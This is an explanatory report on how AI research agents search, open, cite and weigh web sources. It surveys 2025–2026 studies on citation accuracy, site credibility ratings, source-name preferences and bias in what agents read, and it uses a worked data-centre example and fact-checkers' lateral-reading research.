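# Evaluating how AI research agents choose and weigh sources

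## How a research agent comes to rely on a source

A research agent is a computer program that answers a question by searching the web and writing a report with citations. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Other software lets the model send queries to a search engine and open web pages. OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit work in roughly this way. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to such systems, describes them as converging on a cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Ordinary chatbots follow a shorter version of this cycle when they search before answering.

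How well a research agent selects and weighs sources depends on choices it makes well before it writes the report. Most of these choices aren't visible in the finished report, where the reader sees sentences with links, but many are recorded in the trace, which is the log of the agent's queries, the results it saw, the pages it opened and the point at which it stopped.

### The search loop

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a process in which the agent has only three actions: search, fetch a page, and stop. At each step, the agent picks one based on the question, its previous actions and their results. A search returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). A fetch returns the text of one page. After stopping, the agent writes its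 answer from what it has gathered. Some systems add another action. *OpenResearcher* (2026), for example, includes a "find" command that locates a passage inside a long page.

An agent first has to decide whether to search at all, and models differ widely in how often they do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. When an agent does search, writing the query is already a choice about sources, because the wording determines which pages can turn up. In logs donated by users of four chatbots, Amani and colleagues found that the words of the first query came mostly from the conversation, while later queries increasingly drew on results the agent had already received. The trace normally includes the text of each query, though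 OpenAI warns developers that its own log sometimes omits it.

The search engine then returns its ranked list, and the model does not directly control what is on it. In the donated logs, Reddit and YouTube ranked at the top of the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but did not appear in Claude's. The order of the results also affects the agent's answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds with known answers and swapped the positions of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. With the misleading document on top, nine of ten models gave the wrong answer detectably more often. If a trace keeps the list in its original order, an evaluator can distinguish pages the agent passed over from pages that were not in its results.

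Next the agent may open some of the results. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents, which made a median of 14 to 33 searches per question and opened a median of one to three pages. Snippets therefore made up most of the text in front of the model (66–85%). These snippets could run to a few hundred words, so relying on them is less risky than it sounds, but a snippet can still include a figure and cut off the sentence that explains where it came from. The trace shows which pages the agent opened, but not how much the model used the text.

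After each round the agent searches again or stops. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often follow one direction before comparing the alternatives, and that later searches then reinforce it. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can skew the evidence. An early page that supports a claim prompts similar queries, the agent opens more supporting pages, and it stops before it finds any opposing evidence. Liu and colleagues found that failed runs lasted about two to three times as long as successful ones, which seems to conflict with this pattern of stopping early. The findings are probably compatible, because Liu and colleagues used puzzles with one obscure answer, where an agent can tell that it has not found the answer yet. An agent has little reason to continue when the first page appears to settle the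 question. A trace records where the agent stopped but not always why, and sometimes the agent only reached a limit on time or steps.

If the pages disagree, the agent has to settle the conflict. The trace records least about this step, because no action in the loop corresponds to weighing one source against another. A test system may log the model's written reasoning, which sometimes mentions the conflict, but commercial products do not expose that reasoning in full. Evaluators mostly have to infer the weighing from what the agent read and what it wrote. Yu and colleagues used a language model to make this judgment, and found that one agent had overlooked a contradiction or relied too heavily on one source in 10 of 100 traces, and another in 23 of 100. The category covers both faults, so the counts don't show how often an agent noticed a conflict and resolved it badly.

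Last, the agent writes sentences and attaches citations to them, but the citations are not a complete list of what it relied on. OpenAI's interface returns one list of the addresses the model consulted and another of those it cited, and the first is often longer. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported by a search result that the answer didn't cite, and by none of the pages that it did cite.

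Even a full commercial log may not let an outside evaluator read what the agent read. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search function, shows a log with the query, the address, title and age of each result, and up to 150 characters of each passage cited, but the text of the results is encrypted. To read a page, the evaluator has to fetch it again, and it may have changed by then. Partly for this reason, researchers often run agents in a closed setting with a candidate pool, which is a fixed set of documents available for a question, whether or not the agent opens them. Xiao and colleagues use such a pool to test whether the documents an agent read lean the same way as the pool as a whole. Checking whether citations are correct can't answer that, since a report may accurately summarize a one-sided selection.

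### Four questions about a citation

People who complain about an AI system's citations may have quite different faults in mind. It helps to ask four things separately:

1. Does the cited page exist?
2. Does it support the sentence?
3. Is it a good source for that sentence?
4. Where the answer cites several pages, do they confirm one another independently?

The first two are the easiest to automate. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) use a program to extract each cited URL from a report and try to load it. A language model then compares the sentence that cites the page with the page itself and judges whether the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

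An agent can't answer the third question from the page alone. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scores how well the type of publication suits the subject, so a personal blog may be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Of about 760,000 citations, 30.6% misrepresented the page and 27.1% were to an unsuitable type of source. Another check was whether the page's purpose fitted the question, and 0.42% of citations failed all three, which is the rate expected if the failures were independent. So an agent's success on the second question is a poor guide to its success on the third. The type of publication is only a rough measure of quality, because a specialist's blog can be right where an official site is wrong.

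Unlike the others, the fourth question cannot be answered from a single citation, because independence is a property of a set of sources. An evaluator who scores citations one at a time, as in both of these studies, will miss it. A source here is any page, document or person from which someone takes a claim. The origin of the claim is the person, document or measurement it first came from. A copy is a report that repeats an earlier one, word for word, edited or rewritten. Two sources are independent if their information was gathered separately, so that an error in one does not cause the same error in the other. The domain, which is only a site's registered web address, such as example.org, does not establish any of this, since a copy on a new domain adds no new information.

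A widely repeated figure about AI shows how an answer can pass the first two questions and fail the others. Many news articles say that a ChatGPT request uses about 3 watt-hours of energy, ten times as much as a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traced the claim to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that an exchange with a language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". An estimate published later that year multiplied 0.3 watt-hours, the figure for an average search in a 2009 Google blog post, by ten. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, his information was secondhand, and the quoted words mention cost but not energy. Yet 53 of the 100 news articles that Luccioni and colleagues examined in April 2025 gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold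 comparison.

Suppose an agent repeats the comparison and cites three of those articles. The answer passes checks for existence and support, because the links work and the articles contain the claim. But the articles are poor sources for it, because the number behind them combines an outsider's remark with a search estimate from 2009. They also don't confirm one another if all three took the figure from the same chain, which seems likely, though the count records only which figure each article carried, not where its writer found it. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) collects more recent estimates, including about 0.3 watt-hours from the research group Epoch AI and 0.34 from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also includes a calculator's estimate of 1.83 to 6.95 for a short reply. The right number is still in some doubt, and the agreement of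 fifty-odd articles does little to settle it.

### A running example

In this invented example, which later sections also use, someone asks an agent how much power a planned data centre will draw. Eight web pages, each on a different domain, are relevant to the question.

| Page | Where its figure comes from | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company press release | The company | 300 megawatts |
| 2. News agency's wire story | Page 1 | 300 megawatts |
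| 3. First newspaper | Reprint of page 2 | 300 megawatts |
| 4. Second newspaper | Reprint of page 2 | 300 megawatts |
| 5. Trade site | Rewrite of page 1 | 300 megawatts |
| 6. Encyclopedia article | Citation of page 3 | 300 megawatts |
| 7. Blog | Citation of page 6 | 300 megawatts |
| 8. County permit file | The permit record | 180 megawatts |

Pages 2 to 7 are all direct or indirect copies of page 1, so the 300-megawatt figure has only one origin. The blog is four steps away from the press release, and its only link leads to an encyclopedia, which looks like a separate authority.

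An agent could easily go wrong here without inventing anything. Its first query returns the press release, the newspapers and the trade site, with 300 megawatts in every snippet. The permit file, whose title is a reference number, is far down the list or missing. The agent stops searching, writes that the centre will draw 300 megawatts, and cites pages 3, 4 and 5, which all exist and support the sentence.

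Reading more evenly would not necessarily help the agent. Xiao and colleagues' main measure gives each document in the pool a score between −1 and 1, based on which side of a claim it supports, and averages the scores with equal weight. If each page here scores 1 for supporting 300 megawatts or −1 for opposing it, the average is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75, strongly in favour. If pages with the same origin are counted only once, the average is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Xiao and colleagues note that their method also allows weights that discount duplicates, but someone has to identify the duplicates first.

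The example doesn't show which figure is right. The 300 megawatts might be the site's eventual size and the 180 its first phase. Or the company might have given the county the lower number itself, which would make the permit less independent of the company than it looks. A careful agent would open the file to check, or at least report both figures.

The criteria in the following sections come from three practices that people used to judge sources long before research agents existed. Intelligence services grade the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of a particular claim. Professional fact-checkers who land on an unfamiliar site leave it to see what others say about whoever is behind it. A familiar rule in journalism is that a claim needs confirmation from someone who did not get it from the first source, and none of the six copies can provide that for the figure of 300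 megawatts.

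## Measuring which pages an agent opens and cites

Most tests of research agents start from the finished report because anyone can collect one. This method works on any commercial product and doesn't require a log of the agent's steps, but the evaluator sees only the pages the agent cited.

### Testing the finished report

Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 language models, each running as an agent with web search. Their program assigned every citation to a sentence, and a citation at the end of a passage also counted for the uncited sentences before it. Each pair of sentence and cited page then got separate pass-or-fail grades for whether the link loads, whether the page is on the sentence's topic, and whether it supports the sentence's facts. A language model graded topic and facts, and a pair failed on facts if the model could not confirm that every fact was on the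 page.

For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims that cited them much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. So a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the sentence citing it is correct.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls (actions such as running a search) that two of the models could make, from 2 to 150. Factual support for GPT-5.4 fell from 79% at 2 calls to 46% at 10 and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more slowly, from 80% to 58%. The scores for links and topic stayed above 92% throughout, so they did not reflect the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible, but their scoring rule may have contributed. If deeper searches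 led to longer passages between citations, the rule would have matched more sentences to pages that were not cited as their source.

Some evidence points the other way. In the answers that Seo and colleagues collected from ten models, the share of citations that misrepresented their page fell from 35% to 28% as the number of citations per answer rose, but the share from unsuitable types of source rose from 22% to 31%. Citing more pages is not the same as searching for longer, so these results can hold alongside the finding about longer searches. Together, though, they don't show that more research makes agents less accurate in general.

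Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, examine whether an answer needed all the sources it listed, which neither study above does. They put 303 questions to nine AI search and deep-research products. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. For each answer they built two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites. The other marks which sources support it, cited or not, as judged by a language model given the full text of each page.

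They derive eight measures from the grids and the wording of the answer. The right-hand column gives the values for their example, an answer with seven statements and five listed sources.

| Measure | What it records | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether a debate answer gives only one side | No |
| Overconfident answer | Whether it is one-sided and also very confident | No |
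| Relevant statements | Share of statements that address the question | 6/7 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 0/5 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1/6 |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to support everything that has support | 3/5 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 4/7 |
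| Citation thoroughness | Share of supporting sources that the answer cites in the right place | 4/10 |

Source necessity is the closest measure of whether a long list of sources adds anything. Calculating it means finding the smallest group of sources that still supports every supported statement. Among the deep-research products, it ranged from 5.5% for Perplexity to 87.5% for GPT-5. A low score can mean that the sources repeat one another or that they support very little. The second explanation fits Perplexity better, because its listed sources failed to support 97.5% of its relevant statements. The published percentages may also differ somewhat from the definition, because the algorithm that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues name solves a related problem, minimum vertex cover, whose answer need not be the smallest supporting group.

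Source necessity also doesn't distinguish independent confirmation from repetition. In the data-centre example, the agent cites three copies of the company's figure. Any one of them supports the sentence, so source necessity is 1/3. The low score seems useful here, but citing three engineers who had each measured the power draw separately would also score 1/3. An agent could reach 100% by citing a single source for every claim and never looking for confirmation.

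In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) grade the pages themselves. They took 100 questions from five existing collections, covering shopping, multi-step reasoning, fact-checking, debate and community forums. Eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google returned a total of 3,996 sources. Each source gets a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three assess the content's relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five assess freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the reputation of the domain and a readable layout. The overall score, out of 100, gives each of the three content measures one and a half times the weight of each of the others.

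GPT-5 scored 89.1, and all the others scored between 78.3 and 83.4. Google's plain search results scored 79.9 and ranked in the middle. GPT-5 led on six of the eight measures, but its sources were slightly less relevant to the question than Google's.

A language model graded the pages, using as examples 45 pages that two graduate students had scored by hand. Its average error was between 0.37 and 0.56 points on seven measures and 0.91 on freshness. Jin and colleagues appear to have measured these errors on the same 45 pages, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Random errors should mostly cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a consistent bias toward one kind of page would not. GPT-5's lead is probably real, but the order of the other eleven is less reliable. One author is affiliated with the company behind Gensee, the search tool that came third.

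The "factual accuracy" score partly measures how well a page shows its evidence. A page gets 5 if it backs its claims with primary sources, such as government or scientific documents, and 3 if its claims are plausible but unsupported. In the data-centre example, the press release has a date, a clear owner and a tidy layout. The county permit file might have no named author and a confusing layout, so it could easily get a lower total score.

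### Ratings for whole sites

Looking up a published rating for the site takes less work. Several evaluations use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates media outlets and covers about 8,000 domains.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four chat assistants on 100 claims from fact-checking articles, each worded six ways. In some wordings the user wanted to check the claim, and in others the user already believed it. The study then calculated the shares of cited sources rated as having high and low credibility.

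| Assistant | Credible | Not credible | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

The last column shows that a small share of bad citations can affect a much larger share of conversations. About 2% of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility, but it cited so many sources that roughly one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, about three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

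*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) applied the same ratings to answers to real questions from chatbot users. About 76% of the sources GPT-5.4 retrieved were highly credible, the largest share of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share was 67% on simple factual questions and 72% on questions that call for analysis, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was 63% and 70%.

These percentages cover only some of the sites that agents cite. Vykopal and colleagues excluded sites without a rating, and Qwen Chat, which came second in their ranking, cited the highest proportion of unrated sites. Ceron and colleagues excluded even more, scoring only news, scientific, government, encyclopedic and archival sites and dropping blogs, social media, companies and non-profit organizations. An agent that cited one well-rated newspaper and nine obscure blogs would therefore get a perfect score.

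Coverage also depends on where a site is from. Ceron and colleagues note that the ratings cover only Western sources and that an evaluation in another language would need different ones. In the test by Vykopal and colleagues, three of the four assistants had their lowest credibility score on local claims. The assistants may have found worse sources for these claims, or the ratings may cover fewer of the relevant sites, and the score can't show which. Vykopal and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may have regional or cultural biases.

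The most basic weakness is that a site gets one grade for everything it publishes, so a newspaper's own investigation counts the same as a company press release it reprints. Seo and colleagues' grid, which grades the type of publication against the subject, partly fixes this. It also revealed a trade-off that a single rating would hide. GPT-5 cited unsuitable types of source only 8% of the time but misrepresented the page in 42% of its citations, while Claude Haiku cited unsuitable types 30% of the time and misrepresented the page in 12%. But the grid has no cell for reprints, and neither it nor a site rating accounts for why an answer cites a page. An answer may have good reason to link to a propaganda site, for example to show where a false story began.

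In the data-centre example, both newspapers would probably have good ratings. The permit file's domain might have no rating, in which case Ceron and colleagues would exclude the file. Vykopal and colleagues would count it as credible because it is on a government site. An agent that cited only the newspapers would score very well on either measure.

### Comparing the pages shown with the pages picked

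When an agent cites a poor source, its finished report can't show whether the agent saw a better one. Seo and colleagues found that the company behind a model accounted for 88–96% of the variation in citation quality among the ten models they tested, and they suspect that the companies' search systems are the cause. But each company also trains its own models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of search from that of training.

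Jin and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, with each of two search tools. Changing from the worse tool to the better one raised the non-reasoning model's source score from 70.1 to 76.0 but lowered the reasoning model's from 75.8 to 74.1. The effect of the search tool depended on the model using it, so a score for one combination is weak evidence of how good either the model or the tool is.

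To study how an agent chooses sources, an evaluator needs to know which results it saw as well as which it picked. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) recorded both for 12 models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. Each search returned up to ten results.

Suppose an agent picks hotels listed on Booking.com more often than hotels listed on Expedia. It may favour the site, but perhaps Booking.com's hotels suited the request better or stood higher on the page. Song and colleagues rule out these other explanations in steps:

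1. A language model checks each result against every requirement in the request. It works from the title and text, with web addresses and site names removed, so it cannot favour a site by name.
2. Song and colleagues pair results from different sites that meet exactly the same requirements.
3. They show the agent the same list repeatedly, rotating it until every result has been in every position once, and compare the paired results at the same position.
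4. A statistical model turns these comparisons into one score per site, allowing for the fact that some sites faced stronger competition than others. A score of 0.10 means that the agent should pick a result from that site 10 percentage points more often than an equally suitable one from an average site.

In each of the three areas, all 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. These preferences could outweigh a difference in quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent picked exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent picked the worse one 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites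 were reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

The site's name caused part of the preference. When Song and colleagues swapped the site labels on otherwise identical results, agents picked the same text more often under the preferred label. The difference was between 9 and 21 percentage points for research papers and as much as 65 for products. Some of the preference remained when the researchers hid the names.

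In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues showed one way such a habit can form. They invented pairs of shopping sites and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. One site's label appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples. After training, the models chose that site's product 70–75% of the time even when both products were equally good.

A preference of this kind is not always a fault in a research agent. The judge in this study measures how well a result fits a request, such as whether a hotel has a pool. For a factual question, two snippets can be equally relevant but give different numbers, and the publisher's record is then a legitimate reason to prefer one. An agent that ignored the source completely would do poor research. The design can show that the name on a page influences the choice, but an evaluator needs other evidence to decide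 whether it should.

### Estimating what the whole pool supports

Song and colleagues examine choices within one list of results. Xiao and colleagues look at the whole search and compare the documents an agent opened with the candidate pool.

They want to estimate the pool's average score, which is 0.75 in the data-centre example. Because the agent doesn't open documents at random, the average score of the documents it opened is a biased estimate.

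Opinion pollsters have a similar problem when some groups rarely answer the phone, and they give more weight to the people from those groups who do answer. Xiao and colleagues apply the same idea to documents. Before the search starts, a simple model predicts the score of every document in the pool. The search then reveals the true scores of the few that the agent opens, and the method uses the prediction errors on those to correct the average prediction:

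estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

The sum runs over the rounds of search that took place, with one document opened in each. The terms are:

- m̄, the average predicted score over the whole pool
- K, the maximum number of rounds
- Yₜ, the true score of the document opened in round t
- mₜ, the score predicted for that document, so Yₜ − mₜ is the prediction error
- N, the number of documents in the pool
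- pₜ, the probability that the agent would pick that document in that round
- sₜ, the probability that the search would get as far as round t

Dividing by pₜ gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open, since each run that opened one represents the many that didn't. Dividing by sₜ does the same for late rounds. If half of all runs stop after the first round, a second-round error counts double.

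The data-centre example, where seven pages score 1 and the permit file scores −1, can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the agent opens only one page, picking the permit file with probability 0.02 and each of the others with probability 0.14, and the prediction is 0.5 for every page. With only one round, K and sₜ are both 1.

- If the agent opens one of the seven, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.5/(8 × 0.14) ≈ 0.95.
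- If it opens the permit file, the estimate is 0.5 − 1.5/(8 × 0.02) ≈ −8.9.

Over many runs the average is 0.98 × 0.946 − 0.02 × 8.875 = 0.75, which is the true value. A plain average of the opened pages would give 0.96. Xiao and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average even when the predictions are bad, as long as the probabilities are correct and none is zero.

But an estimate of −8.9 on a scale from −1 to 1 is useless to someone with a single trace. The full method therefore restricts estimates to the valid range, then keeps only part of the correction, usually about half. With half the correction, the estimates for the two cases in the example become 0.72 and −0.25. Their long-run average of 0.70 is slightly off, but the estimate from a single run can no longer be wildly wrong.

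Xiao and colleagues tested the method on MS2, a collection of medical studies grouped by the reviews that summarize them. Two fairly small models searched for evidence on 200 review questions, each with a pool of about 16 studies on average. The researchers put supporting evidence first in some runs and opposing evidence first in others. Reordering doesn't change which studies are in the pool, so a good estimate should barely change.

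A second test used Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 debate questions. The researchers kept the agent's planning and writing but replaced its search tool with one that searched a fixed set of documents. The table gives the results after four documents on MS2 and after two with Open Deep Research. "Shift" is how far the estimate moved when the order changed. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

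| Estimate | MS2: error | MS2: shift | Public agent: error | Public agent: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of opened documents | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| Partial correction | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On MS2, the partial correction cut the error by 9% and the shift by 39%. The full correction did worse than plain averaging, so applying it only partially matters a great deal. With the public agent, the error fell by 60%, but the predictions alone (second row) did nearly as well without using the trace.

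In a further test with up to ten rounds, an even simpler method was more accurate than the correction, with an error of 0.243 against 0.310. The simpler method moved the average of the opened documents three quarters of the way towards the typical answer on other questions. The correction was less sensitive to the order of the documents, though. The experiments are strong evidence that the average of what an agent opened can be badly misleading, but weaker evidence for this particular correction.

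### Comparing two ways of searching

Xiao and colleagues prove that the corrected estimates can't be used to compare two search policies, meaning two ways of choosing documents and deciding when to stop. The better the correction works, the more of the difference between the policies it removes. Suppose one search engine puts the newspapers first and another puts the permit file first. An agent that opens two pages reads two supporting pages in the first case, for an average of 1. In the second it reads the permit file and a newspaper, for an average of 0. But a correct estimator has an expected value of 0.75, the pool average, in both cases, so the expected difference between the two estimates is zero.

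Researchers can measure a policy's effect by changing it and comparing what the agent opens. Xiao and colleagues did this with 4,800 runs on MS2. They varied whether the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and whether the agent or a fixed limit of ten rounds ended the search. They ran each of the four combinations three times for each question and model.

The effect of letting the agent choose was fairly consistent across repeats, with a reliability of about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The effect of stopping had a reliability of only 0.10, so a few runs aren't enough to estimate how an agent's stopping habits affect a particular question. Differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the effect of the agent's choices, with rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.27. A better way to find out whether a new version of an agent reads more evenly is to run both versions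 several times on the same pool and compare the documents they open.

### What live web search does not provide

The correction requires a complete list of the documents the agent could have found, which doesn't exist for the open web. It also requires the probability of every choice. In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues' own software drew each document at random from known probabilities, but a commercial agent's log records at best which page it opened. An evaluator could try to estimate the probabilities. In one simulation, estimates based on visible features of the ranking worked about as well as the true values, but the evaluator could see everything that mattered.

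Every document must also have some chance of selection, but many web pages have none because the search engine hasn't indexed them or ranks them too low. In that case, Xiao and colleagues replace the single estimate with a range that allows the missing documents to have any score from −1 to 1. If the agent could never reach the permit file, one eighth of the pool is missing. The other seven pages average 1, so the pool average must lie between 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75 and 7/8 + 1/8 = 1. In a live search, nobody knows what share is missing, so an evaluator can only try different assumptions.

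Even a perfect estimate of the pool average would count the company's figure seven times. If the seven pages had instead reported seven separate measurements and otherwise looked the same, the evidence for 300 megawatts would be far stronger, but the pool average, the site ratings and the source-necessity score would not change. None of these measures depends on where a page got its information, so an evaluator cannot use them to determine whether the sources are independent.

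## Checking an unfamiliar source by looking elsewhere

Site ratings can't help with the many unrated sites that research agents come across. People face the same problem. Guides for students often recommend checking whether the page names an author, gives references and looks professional. Professional fact-checkers instead leave the page quickly to see what others say about it, a habit known as lateral reading.

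### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared 10 fact-checkers from news and fact-checking organizations with 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Participants worked on live websites, could search freely, and thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens.

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to judge the reliability of two web pages about bullying, each from an organization of American paediatricians. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advises schools not to single out any group of pupils in their anti-bullying programmes. All ten fact-checkers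 judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five of the historians wavered between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College's.

The College's page had an abstract, a list of references, a doctor's name and a .org address. Seven historians commented on the references, mostly as a reason to trust the page, and students praised the layout. One fact-checker left the page after eight seconds, read the College's Wikipedia entry and looked at the sources it linked to. When he came back to the page, he recognized that its advice against singling out groups was aimed at programmes for gay pupils. He said he would have missed this if he had read only the page.

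In a second task, participants judged a minimumwage.com article that argues higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organization. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both. Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's website mentions the firm, so participants could not discover the connection by reading those sites, however carefully. The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before reaching a conclusion. One historian also tried to look elsewhere, but typed the site's name as ordinary words and got a page of results from the organization she was investigating.

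A third task asked who had paid the legal costs of nine pupils who sued California over teachers' job protection. The answer was David Welch, a technology entrepreneur. This time the students were fastest and the fact-checkers slowest, because the fact-checkers read the search results before opening any. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint. One fact-checker studied the results for nearly 20 seconds, skipped the first three, which all had ties to Welch's organization, and opened three news reports and Wikipedia. A historian went straight to the original court filing and spent nearly three minutes on it, but this primary source couldn't answer the question because it never mentioned Welch.

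| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judgment of the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Minimum-wage site, before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find the firm | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
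| Lawsuit: quality of the answer (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit: average time to find Welch | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The times cover only those who left the page or found the answer. Two historians and nine students never left the College's page.

The gaps on the first two tasks are too large to put down to chance, even with ten people in a group. But the scoring favours lateral reading, since only someone who identified the firm could get full marks on the minimum-wage site. The fact-checkers also knew more about publishers to begin with, and Wineburg and McGrew think lateral reading depends on this knowledge. So the results don't show how much of the fact-checkers' advantage comes from lateral reading alone.

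### Whether people can learn it

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, studied 230 students in a first-year civics course at an American public university. Of these, 136 learned lateral reading over six sessions, with three homework assignments, and 94 took the usual course. Each of the four instructors taught both kinds of class. Before and after the classes, students judged four pieces of online content and explained their reasoning. An answer earned the top score of 4 if the student looked elsewhere and reached the right judgment.

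Before the lessons, only 7% of students earned a 4 on any problem. Afterwards, the taught students averaged 2.22 points per problem and the comparison group 1.15. The taught students earned a 4 on about one problem in four, and the comparison group almost never did. After adjusting for differences such as instructor and homework, taught students had 5.7 times the odds of a higher score and 36 times the odds of a 4. The estimate of 36 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 7 to 185) because the comparison group earned so few 4s. The raw results give a better sense of the effect, which was large, although 39% of the taught students still didn't earn a single 4.

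Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested six lessons in the high schools of one American district. According to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, about 500 pupils took part and half of them received the lessons. The taught pupils doubled their scores but still earned only half the available points. Some of the test tasks involved other skills, such as spotting sponsored articles, so the scores don't measure lateral reading alone. Andrews calls the study a randomized experiment, but the paper's abstract describes a matched comparison, which is weaker evidence if pupils or classes were not assigned at random. An earlier pilot with 441 pupils also found higher scores after the lessons but had no comparison group. The pilot led Wineburg and colleagues to teach fewer strategies and spend more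 time on lateral reading.

Brodsky and colleagues also found that students' accounts of their own habits were unreliable. Before the lessons, students said they checked sources somewhere between "sometimes" and "often", but almost none did so on the test. Evaluators have a similar reason to look at an agent's trace, when they can, rather than rely on its description of how it checks sources.

### When searching makes things worse

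Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments on whether searching helps people judge recent news stories. Six professional fact-checkers rated each story, and the researchers used their most common verdict to label it "true" or "false or misleading". In studies 1 and 5, the researchers prompted one group to search but not another. In studies 2 to 4, the same people judged a story before and after searching. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of stories that people rated as true.

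| Study | When people judged the stories | False or misleading stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Within 72 hours, Covid-19 stories only | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Within 72 hours, with Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

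Searching seems to have made people more trusting overall. In studies 1 and 5, belief in true stories rose more than belief in false ones, so searching was not simply harmful. Study 2 is more worrying, because 17.6% of the people who had correctly called a story false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed a story changed their answer to false.

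Aslett and colleagues suspect that some searches lead into data voids, topics on which search engines have little reliable material to return. In study 5, searching raised belief in false stories among people who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable sites. People chose their own search terms, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the difference in effect.

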